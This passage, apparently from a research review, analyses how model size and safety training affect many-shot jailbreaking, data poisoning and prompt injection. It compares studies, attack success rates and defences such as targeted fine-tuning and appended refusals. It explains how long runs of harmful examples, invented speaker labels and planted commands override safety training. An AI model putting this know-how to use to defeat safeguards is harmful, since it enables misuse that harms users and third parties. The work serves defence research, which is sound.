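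Size had a clearer effect on the starting odds. When Arora and colleagues trained the models further on just one of the five sources, the starting odds eventually shifted abruptly towards that source, but larger models needed more training to reach the shift. If real models behave the same way, the same amount of safety training would leave a larger model with higher odds of the unwanted behaviour. Size would then be a weakness even if larger models learned no faster from the prompt.

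In a second set of runs, every model trained for the same number of steps, and the effects of size looked bigger than they were because the small models had not finished learning. Comparisons between commercial models of different sizes could have the same problem. Arora and colleagues also caution that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, since equations with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

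### Flipped labels

Experiments on word labels give a cleaner test of whether size helps a prompt override training, because the prompt only has to override the ordinary meaning of a word. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models examples in which positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", then asked them to label a new review and scored the answer against the truth. Accuracy stays normal if a model ignores the examples and drops below 50%, the level of guessing, if it adopts the new rule. A model that normally scores 80% would score 20% if it followed the flipped examples perfectly.

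The flipped-label experiment used six tasks, with 16 examples per label and 100 test questions per task. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models and Google's PaLM at 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Larger models often followed the flipped labels, while small ones hardly changed their answers. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, and to as low as 31% for PaLM.

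The evidence on size is less clear than the paper's title suggests. No GPT-3 model went far below 50%, not even the one with 175 billion parameters, so Jerry Wei and colleagues count all GPT-3 models as "small". This is close to circular, because it classifies models by the behaviour that size is supposed to explain. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the paper's size ordering for them is an assumption. The PaLM comparison is the strongest evidence, because those models had the same training data and procedure and differed only in size.

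A companion test replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn the task only from the examples. Larger models lost less accuracy from the change and gained more from each additional example. Anthropic's explanation depends on this kind of faster learning. But larger models don't always learn faster, since Anil and colleagues' own double scaling law gave the same learning rate at every size on two ordinary tasks.

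Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM with meaningless labels. The gain was largest for the smallest model, which improved by 9.6 percentage points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Yet no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below chance when the labels were flipped. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improved learning from examples but increased reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more. A model can therefore get better at in-context learning while becoming harder to sway. Other kinds of tuning may not have this effect, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and readily followed the flipped labels.

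Later studies confirm that prompts can override word meanings to some extent, but they don't support a sharp size threshold:

- *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with as many examples as would fit. They usually learned flipped labels significantly less well than normal ones.
- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested learned flipped labels on one group of tasks, including two with only 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion parameters.
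- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In-context learning still struggled badly when "yes" and "no" changed places, while fine-tuning (further training on the task) did much better.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) draws the strongest negative conclusion, that models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels at all. Its main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero across eight models. But the rate would be zero for any model of any size, because the paper counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

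The paper also reports evidence against a link between size and susceptibility. With eight flipped examples, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on film reviews fell from 90.4% to 47.4%. That drop is about as large as the one for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was given more examples, although GPT-3's result is an average over six tasks. The Llama model is also newer and instruction-tuned, so training seems to matter at least as much as parameter count.

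Gao and Gao offer a possible reason why nobody has found a clear threshold. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. When the labels are meaningful words, these heads carry only the part of the answer that follows the examples, while the part that follows word meaning arises elsewhere in the model. With flipped labels, the two parts support opposite answers. A model would then follow the flipped labels once the first part became stronger than the second, and when this happens could depend on the task and the training as well as on size. The heads also kept the same function after instruction tuning, which fits Flan-PaLM's mixture of better learning and greater resistance.

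### A theory that does involve size

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) set out to derive the flipped-label result mathematically. They studied a single attention layer that learns to predict a number from examples, and measured its size by how many features of the input it can use at once. The best small model uses only the most important features. A bigger one also picks up minor features, which may be useful or may be noise.

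When the important features are all the task requires, the extra error of the bigger model is approximately

((*r*′ − *r*) / *M*) × (signal + noise)

Here *r* and *r*′ are the numbers of features that the smaller and larger models use, *M* is the number of examples in the prompt, "signal" is the strength of the real pattern, and "noise" is the variance of the mistakes in the labels. A larger *r*′ means more error, and this extra error grows as the labels get noisier. A second derivation, which measures size by the number of attention heads, gives a similar result. In one case, a model with four heads takes in half as much noise as a model with eight.

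This theory predicts that bad examples will do more damage to larger models, but it treats the bad labels as random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. With 4 features in the small model and 16 in the large one, the first factor in the formula falls from 0.75 for 16 examples to about 0.05 for 256. The larger model's disadvantage therefore almost disappears as the prompt gets longer, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking it grows. An attacker's examples all push in the same direction, as do labels that are flipped every time, so they don't cancel out. The theory better describes how models handle random errors than how they respond to a consistent false pattern.

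Shi and colleagues also repeated the flipped-label experiment on Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples. Flipped labels reduced accuracy more in larger models, both before and after chat training, with a similar or stronger effect before chat training. This is useful support for the trend because outsiders can inspect these models. It does not show that the proposed mechanism is correct, since an account based on faster learning predicts the same result.

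### Prompt length as a rival explanation

These accounts all assume that the content of the examples matters. But Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples and even meaningless text weakened refusals about as much as harmful examples did, which suggests that a long prompt alone may be enough to weaken them. In-context learning could still explain the effect of the harmless examples, since they show an assistant answering every question, but not the effect of the meaningless text.

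But length cannot explain all of Anthropic's results. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after showing it examples from other harmful categories. Examples from a mixture of categories worked as well as examples of deception, but examples about discrimination alone did not work at the same numbers of shots. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics in Llama and Qwen models. They suggest the difference may be because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

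A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B may help to reconcile the findings. In the base model, Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples led to more harmful answers while harmless ones had little effect, as the learning account predicts. Compared with the base model, the instruction-tuned version was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Meta has reported that fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot attacks. This may have taught the model to refuse after a run of harmful examples, which would hide any learning from them. This is only a guess, but it would explain why harmless text of the same length did more damage.

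An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the prompt's content while keeping its length and opening instruction the same. The most informative content would be a long series of refusals, which should make a model more likely to comply with the final request if length is the cause, but less likely if the model learns from the examples. If it does learn from examples, meaningless text should have little effect.

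Running the same test on every size in a model family would show what causes the trend with size. If compliant examples outperform meaningless text by a wider margin in larger models, that would support the idea that larger models learn harmful patterns faster. If larger models give way more often regardless of what fills the prompt, better in-context learning is the wrong explanation, and the problem is how well safety training holds up over long inputs. Kim and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to meaningless text, which favours the second explanation. But their tests also included a hostile instruction, and larger models may have followed it better.

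### Faster learning from poisoned training data

Larger models also seem to learn faster than smaller ones when harmful examples are in their training data instead of the prompt. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on data that contained a small share of harmful material, to imitate deliberate misuse, careless data collection and sabotage by an outsider. The larger models picked up the harmful behaviour more quickly, even from very little exposure.

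Fine-tuning on poisoned data resembles many-shot jailbreaking, which makes a general link between size and fast learning more plausible. But fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so its effect carries over to every later conversation, while the effect of a many-shot prompt ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning also works by repeatedly adjusting the parameters to make the harmful answers more likely, and size can affect how much each adjustment achieves. The parameters don't change while a model reads a prompt, so a model that learns quickly from poisoned data could still learn slowly from examples in its context.

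Bowen and colleagues' result also fits poorly with the toy models of Arora and colleagues, in which further training changed the larger models' starting odds more slowly. The toy models were far smaller, learned from artificial text, and were trained further to suppress behaviours they already had. Size may make harmful behaviour easier to add and harder to remove, but no experiment has tested both on the same models.

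## What safety training does to the many-shot curve

If larger models pick up harmful patterns faster, the obvious remedy is more safety training. Its success depends on which part of the many-shot curve it changes. It can raise the intercept *C* (the curve's starting height), lower the exponent α or raise the floor *K*.

A higher intercept only delays the attack. In the earlier example, with *C* at 10, α at 0.5 and *K* at 0, an attacker needed 100 shots to bring the negative log-likelihood down to 1. Doubling *C* raises that number to 400. Halving the exponent does far more:

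| Intercept *C* | Shots needed, α = 0.5 | Shots needed, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 2,560,000 |

Examples in Anthropic's longest prompts average about 340 tokens. At that length, 400 examples take about 136,000 tokens and fit in a million-token context window, but 10,000 take 3.4 million and don't. A higher intercept may therefore be enough to protect a model with a short window, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again. A drop from 20 to 10 would cancel the gain.

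### Training that raised only the intercept

Anil and colleagues first measured the curve at several points during ordinary post-training. They used the insult test during supervised training (imitating good answers) and added the deception requests during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose each time, but the exponent did not fall.

Reinforcement learning can also change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, which could raise the intercept without making the model safer. To check this, the researchers varied the temperature, which controls this spread. Even the best setting lowered the intercept only slightly compared with how much it rose during training, so a change in spread was not the main cause of the rise.

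They then trained models specifically to resist the attack. The supervised training prompts had one to ten examples and covered every combination of harmless and harmful example questions, example answers and final questions. The target answer was always harmless. When the researchers tested the trained models with up to 30 examples, the intercept had risen again and the exponent had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten shots, using a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result. Raising the share of attack prompts in the training mix to as much as half made no real difference.

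After supervised training, harmless examples in the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the models already gave one without them. Harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely, so the training had changed the models' default behaviour but had not stopped them from learning a harmful pattern from the prompt.

These tests leave some doubt about the exponent. The plotted values for harmful answers stay between roughly 240 and 330 over the short range of shots, so a modest change in slope would be hard to see. The researchers also don't rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

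Arora and colleagues found much the same thing in an open-weight model. They fitted their Bayesian law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests and three personality tests. Instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of the harmful behaviours, which corresponds roughly to the intercept, but enough examples still brought the behaviours back. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may use too little compute, relative to pre-training, to do more.

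Their toy models suggest that heavier training might have a drawback. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the starting odds and also weakened the models' grasp of both the unwanted text and the text they were being trained to prefer.

### Training that flattened the curve

A later experiment contradicts Anthropic's result. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who also worked on the Anthropic paper, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 shots, each followed by an appropriate answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, meant to preserve the model's normal abilities.

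Half of the attacks used made-up speaker labels. Special markers normally identify each speaker in a chat model's input, but a company that hosts the model can strip them from anything a user submits, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes.

Before fine-tuning, long attacks that used the real markers often worked. Afterwards they almost never did:

| Test set | Inappropriate answers before | After |
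|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21% | 4% |
| Insults | 96% | 0% |

The third set allowed only 28 shots, compared with 48 for the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 100 questions for each rate, and GPT-4 Turbo, used as a second judge, gave similar figures.

Ackerman and Panickssery also measured the slope. On the insult test, it went from −0.013 to 0.001, with a margin of error of 0.001, so added examples no longer had a clear effect. The slope was slightly positive on the second and third sets of harmful requests, but the curve still fell on the first set. They estimate this curve would reach the level where jailbreaks begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens.

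They describe this as about four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues attacked the family with prompts of that length. The projected attack would fit in the context window, but nobody has tested the fine-tuned model on it.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success to the made-up labels in the training data, but prompt length could also explain it. They trained on attacks at least as long as the ones they tested, while Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. A model that had learned to resist only attacks of familiar length would produce a flat curve in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment but not in Anthropic's. Ackerman and Panickssery also fit a straight line with no floor, so they cannot distinguish a lower exponent from a higher *K*, though either would help the defender.

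The fine-tuning did little damage to ordinary in-context learning. Given up to 64 examples and no instructions, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original at turning strings of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens". It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a test of general conversation, compared with 7.85 before, a difference that could easily be chance, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was in style. When judges compared the two versions' replies in long everyday conversations, they preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%.

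The curves flattened even more when the researchers also trained the model to predict some of the harmful replies in the invented dialogue, to sharpen the distinction between the fake assistant and the real one. They abandoned this variation because the model might have learned the harmful behaviour itself.

### Defences added to the prompt

A company can also add text to the user's prompt instead of changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of added text on Claude 2.0 with 205-shot attacks. Putting 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting a warning about possible trickery before the attack and a short reminder after the final question reduced it from 61% to 2%.

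According to the main text, these rates are for deception requests, but according to the appendix, the 256 test questions came from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the success rates at 205 shots without a defence average 59% across the four categories, compared with 73% for deception alone. The researchers did not measure whether the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests or use legitimate examples less well.

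More recently, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, got a similar result by adding one harmful question with a refusal after the user's final question. They used the same example every time. On HarmBench requests, the success rate of many-shot attacks fell sharply for the two open models and by more than half for the two commercial ones:

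| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

It is unclear how many shots the attacks in the middle column used. The paper's table lists 32 for all of them, but in the text, 63.5% is Llama's rate at 64 shots, and Qwen's rate rises from 22% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The benefit at a given number of shots may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, at least for Qwen.

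With the defence in place, the rates stayed low up to 256 shots. At that length, the defence also reduced the success rate from 10.7% to about 2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 12.1% to about 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues did not fit an exponent, though, so harmful answers may still have been growing more likely with more shots.

On Llama, the attack succeeded 58% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. This may explain why Anthropic's refusals, which came before the attack, had little effect, while its warning, which was partly repeated after the question, worked well.

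Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence as temporary fine-tuning. They argue that each harmful example acts like a small training step towards compliance, and that the added refusal acts like a large step back. They recorded a model's internal state as it processed the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. The state moved steadily away from the region typical of harmful questions, and by 16 examples it was in the region typical of harmless questions.

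The movement is useful evidence, but the mathematics does not establish the explanation, because it assumes that examples act like training steps, which is the point in dispute. The account of the defence is also flawed. Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the question cannot change how the model has already represented that question. The refusal more likely works because the model processes it last before answering.

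The measured side effects were small. Llama's average score on seven ability tests, two of which used long documents, fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused on one test rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. MUSE, a defence that retrains the model, raised that share to 28% and still let 25% of the attacks through. But none of the seven tests measures how well a model learns a new task from hundreds of examples, the ability that a defence against many-shot attacks seems most likely to harm.

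### Developers' own results

Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its safety training neutralises many-shot attacks, even with 256 shots. But in outside tests of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, attacks succeeded 44% of the time at 48 shots and 63.5% at 32 or 64. These rates are among the "before" figures above, which come from the model as Meta released it, after that training. The tests used different requests and judges from Meta's, so they don't directly contradict its results, but they show that its training did not stop every version of the attack.

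OpenAI's published tests concern reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-mini and o1-preview, neither of which had special training against the attack. Fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded on a standard set of harmful requests, but up to 25% succeeded on reworded versions. More reasoning did not clearly help with the reworded set. The researchers attribute this to the rewording, which made some requests so ambiguous that answering them may not have broken any rule.

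Arithmetic gave a cleaner test because the right answer was not in doubt. The prompt contained many worked examples with the same error, such as an answer one too high, and the model was instructed to ignore them. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning.

When the false pattern was the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack's success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think the models at first reasoned too little to work out the pattern. This fits the earlier argument that a model must take in a message before it can yield to it, although the researchers varied the amount of reasoning, not model size. A follow-up on attacks more generally, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model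 size does not explain its results.

A low attack success rate on a current commercial model may reflect a filter rather than the model's own resistance. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that 256-shot attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model, so the result doesn't show the model's own many-shot curve.

### The same gain may protect a larger model less

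If larger models have steeper curves, the same rise in the intercept gives them less protection. Doubling *C* multiplies the number of shots needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 but only about 2.5 when α is 0.75:

| Intercept *C* | Shots needed, α = 0.5 | Shots needed, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 22 |
| 20 | 400 | 54 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 137 |

Raising the intercept from 10 to 20 forces an attacker to add 300 examples against the model with the shallower curve, but just over 30 against the model with the steeper one. The steeper model's intercept would have to rise to about 89, almost nine times its original value, before an attack needed 400 shots.

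The Bayesian account leads to a similar conclusion, except that lowering the starting odds of harmful behaviour protects the model even less. Suppose safety training makes those odds about a thousand times smaller. If each example doubles the odds, the attacker needs ten more examples to make up the difference. If each example quadruples them, five are enough. Lower starting odds add a fixed number of examples under the Bayesian account, whereas under the power law they multiply the number needed. How much a given amount of safety training helps therefore depends on which equation holds for long prompts.

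If real models resemble the toy models of Arora and colleagues, a developer would also have to train a larger model for longer to get the same gain, and that gain would give less protection. However, larger real models could learn more from each example of a refusal, which would help them.

No published defence study has measured the exponent before and after training at several model sizes. Ackerman and Panickssery measured it at one size. Chen and colleagues compared different model families but didn't fit the exponent, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of o1-mini and o1-preview. A direct test would be to repeat the Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuning on the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If training brought the exponent close to zero at every size, the larger models' disadvantage would mostly disappear.

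Stripping out the real speaker markers is a simple defence, but it may work less well on larger models. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the markers with made-up ones, the 8B model gave inappropriate answers to no more than 1% of the harmful requests, even without fine-tuning. They suspect that this was partly because the model was too weak to work out what the unfamiliar labels meant. A larger model might be able to work them out, and the defence would then protect it much less than it protects a small one.

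## Misleading prompts on which larger models did worse

Many-shot jailbreaking is one case of the wider question of whether larger models are easier to mislead. In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse. Some of the winning tasks contain a misleading prompt, but in others, which people often cite alongside them, the larger models failed because the prompt influenced them too little.

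### The contest

The organisers, McKenzie and colleagues, asked entrants for at least 300 test questions and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and gave prizes to 11. The smallest model they tested took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to train and the largest about 5 × 10²³. They also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case entrants had tailored their questions to quirks of GPT-3. Hired workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the larger models were not being marked wrong for correct answers.

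Entrants looked for tasks on which larger models did worse, and the organisers chose the 11 clearest cases, so the contest shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are among misleading prompts. All the winners received third prizes because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in the real world. Most of the models were base models, and none of the tasks tests a trained refusal.

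In each task below except Prompt Injection, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

### Correct examples that mislead

In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must decide whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average (0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5), so the answer is no. But the prompt begins with ten worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The answers in these examples are all correct, but a model could reach them by judging either the odds or the outcome.

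Small models scored around 50%. At about 10²² training operations, accuracy fell below chance, which means the larger models had learned the wrong rule from the examples. Of all the winning tasks, this one is the most similar to many-shot jailbreaking, because a model has to be fairly good at in-context learning before the examples can mislead it.

Each prompt in the Repetitive Algebra task contains nine simple equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a question whose answer is 39. A model that can't do algebra will be right if it copies the most common answer and wrong if it copies the latest one. Accuracy fell with size in GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models, apparently because the larger ones copied the latest answer more often. Accuracy rose with size in Google's PaLM, and mostly rose or recovered in Meta's OPT and in a tuned version of GPT-3. Because the results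 differ between model families, this task is weak evidence for a general trend.

### Instructions that larger models ignored

Three other winning tasks set the prompt against something the model learned in training:

- Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the error more often.
- Memo Trap asks for a familiar saying with a new ending. Absence has to make the heart grow "heavy", but larger models more often wrote "fonder".
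- Redefine says that π now means 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models increasingly answered 3 instead of 4.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models hold more strongly to text they have memorised. They cite earlier research in which models ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of their training data.

These tasks instruct the model without trying to deceive it, and the model fails by sticking to what it already knows. If the same tendency applied to deceptive prompts, it would make larger models harder to sway, because a model that ignores an instruction to treat π as 462 might also ignore a false claim about π. Counting all 11 tasks as evidence that larger models are easier to mislead would therefore combine opposite effects.

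Training models to follow instructions did not reliably solve the problem. On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply with size in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tuned models than in their base models, which surprised McKenzie and colleagues. One possible reason is that human raters prefer correctly spelled text, so the training may have strengthened the models' tendency to fix errors.

### The trend reversed in larger models

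Wei and colleagues repeated the tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, the largest of which took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose on the remaining one, Repetitive Algebra. When the researchers added one demonstration, a different question with its answer, to the start of each prompt, the four declining curves became U-shaped or flat.

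| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect, original | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Hindsight Neglect, one demonstration | 53.0% | 21.3% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra, original | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |
| Repetitive Algebra, one demonstration | 8.1% | 24.4% | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Resisting Correction, original | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
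| Resisting Correction, one demonstration | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Memo Trap, original | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Memo Trap, one demonstration | 55.9% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.8% |
| Redefine, original | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine, one demonstration | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |

The largest model can still do poorly on a task with a U-shaped curve. With the original prompts, the 540B model did worse than the 1B model on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap.

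The U-shapes also depend heavily on the 1B PaLM model, which was trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the other three PaLM models were trained on 780 billion. Among those three, accuracy rises with size on Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, and dips slightly before recovering on Memo Trap. Of the five tasks in the table, Redefine is the only one on which their accuracy declines steadily.

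The benefit of a demonstration depended on which one the researchers chose. The results above use a randomly chosen demonstration for each question. When Wei and colleagues used the same demonstration every time, larger models again did worse on one of the four tasks, Pattern Match Suppression. This task asks the model to end a repeating sequence with a surprise. The 1B model did so 2.8% of the time and the 540B model 0.2%.

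### Reconciling Redefine with flipped labels

The Redefine results seem to contradict the flipped-label experiments, in which larger PaLM models more readily abandoned the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative". A low score in the flipped-label test means the model followed the prompt, whereas a low score in Redefine means it ignored the prompt. Both experiments used PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so differences between model families can't explain the conflict.

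The prompts differ in how much evidence they contain. Redefine has one instruction, while the flipped-label prompts have 16 examples of each label, all contradicting its ordinary meaning. Larger models may both remember more strongly what they learned in training and respond more strongly to examples. They would then keep to what they learned when given only an instruction, and abandon it when given many examples.

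If so, adding a demonstration should help larger models more. Wei and colleagues' results mostly fit this prediction:

| Change in accuracy from one demonstration (percentage points) | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | −6.7 | +3.5 | +10.4 | +25.0 |
| Memo Trap | +1.3 | +4.8 | +13.1 | +17.6 |

On Redefine, the largest model also had the most room to improve, and the demonstration brought it roughly level with the others. Room to improve can't explain why the 540B model gained more than the 8B and 62B models on Memo Trap, because it started ahead of them. When every question came with the same demonstration, the gain on Redefine again rose with size, but the gain on Memo Trap was largest at 62B.

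The kind of example also seems to matter. The original Resisting Correction prompt already includes sentences for the model to copy, but in McKenzie and colleagues' published example these sentences contain no errors, so they fit both the rule "copy the sentence" and the rule "write what normally comes next". Adding a complete demonstration, in which an odd sentence is copied unchanged, raised the 540B model's accuracy from 82.7% to 98.4%. Flipped labels are similar in that every example shows the model whether to follow the prompt or its training when the two conflict.

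This explanation does not account for all the results from other model families. McKenzie and colleagues gave some models up to 72 examples. For Redefine on Gopher and Memo Trap on Anthropic's base models, the examples improved accuracy at every size, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. Some memories may be harder to override than others. A well-known saying almost always ends with the same word, whereas the label on a film review depends on the review.

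If the explanation is broadly right, larger models are harder to sway with a single instruction but easier to sway with hundreds of examples, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

Later work confirms that larger models can rely more on what they have memorised. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a programming version of Redefine, in which the prompt swaps the names of two standard Python functions. Larger models preferred code that used the functions in their ordinary sense, which was wrong after the swap. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) assigned new values to physical constants and units of measurement. As model size increased, accuracy fell and false confidence rose. Changing the prompting strategy or the answer format affected the results but did not stop models from falling back on memorised values.

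### GPT-4 and reasoning models

OpenAI gave McKenzie and colleagues GPT-4's results on five tasks but no details of the model, so the results show how a more capable model performed but not the effect of size. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Repetitive Algebra, did well on two reasoning tasks, and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. It scored below chance on Memo Trap, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

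OpenAI separately reported that GPT-4 scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect, after accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. The contrast with Memo Trap suggests that a capable model can infer the intended task despite misleading examples, yet still rely too heavily on memorised text.

By mid-2025, most of these tasks had become easy for reasoning models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Most of these models were almost perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, more reasoning improved the two OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The tasks had been public since the contest, so the models may have seen them in training.

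New prompts can still mislead models. Gema and colleagues told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical puzzles, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. They varied the amount of reasoning, not model size, so the results don't show whether a larger model would be more easily distracted.

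### Commands hidden in the text

Of the contest's tasks, Prompt Injection most closely resembles an attack. The model has to copy sentences and ignore a command in the last one, such as one to list the Seven Dwarfs. Small models could not copy the sentences. Models trained with about 10²¹ operations did the task well, but beyond that point performance worsened in every model family. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the larger models had begun to obey the planted command.

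The score supports this conclusion only indirectly. It is the loss, or negative log-likelihood, of the correct continuation, which in the published example is only the first word of the copied sentence. A high loss means that the model would probably begin some other way, which could be obeying the command, refusing it or commenting on it. The score may also get worse only because models make the same mistakes with more confidence.

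In Wei and colleagues' tests, PaLM's loss rose from 0.3 at 1B to 1.8 at 8B and 2.2 at 62B, then fell to 1.7 at 540B. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 74%, 17%, 11% and 18% for the correct continuation. Wei and colleagues classify this as inverse scaling despite the slight improvement at 540B. With one demonstration, the 540B model's loss dropped to 0.4, a probability of about 67%.

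Size may not be the main cause of the later decline. Among the larger models, the highest losses were in families that OpenAI and Anthropic had tuned to be more helpful, and training to follow instructions could create this weakness without any change in size.

McKenzie and colleagues expected larger models to remain more vulnerable to prompt injection, because developers did not train models to distinguish instructions from other text. They suggested fixing this by marking the different parts of the input during training.

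### Later studies of prompt injection

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, told models to translate 817 questions but added a command to answer them instead. They counted a response as a translation if it ended with a question mark. When translating from English into German and French, GPT-3 and InstructGPT did best at the second or third of four sizes and much worse at the largest. Two later OpenAI models, which the study treats as the same size as the largest, reversed the decline, so its cause was probably training rather than parameter count.

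Meta's Llama 2 models gave conflicting results. When the prompt contained no example, the base models translated less reliably as size increased. However, when translating out of English, they often repeated the English question, which the question-mark test counts as a success. With one example, their performance rose with size or followed a slightly U-shaped curve. The chat versions showed a clear U-shape under attack, although their performance without an attack rose with size.

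Sun and Miceli-Barone also found that models were more likely to answer a question instead of translating it when the question was in English, the language that dominates their training data. In the attack tests, the average rate of successful translation was 62.9% from German into English but 48.6% from English into German. A planted command may therefore be more distracting in a language the model knows better, but the gap also appeared without any attack, so the command can't be the whole cause.

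More recently, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested five sizes of Qwen 2.5 and one Llama model on 480 prompts, which they built from 40 planted commands:

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
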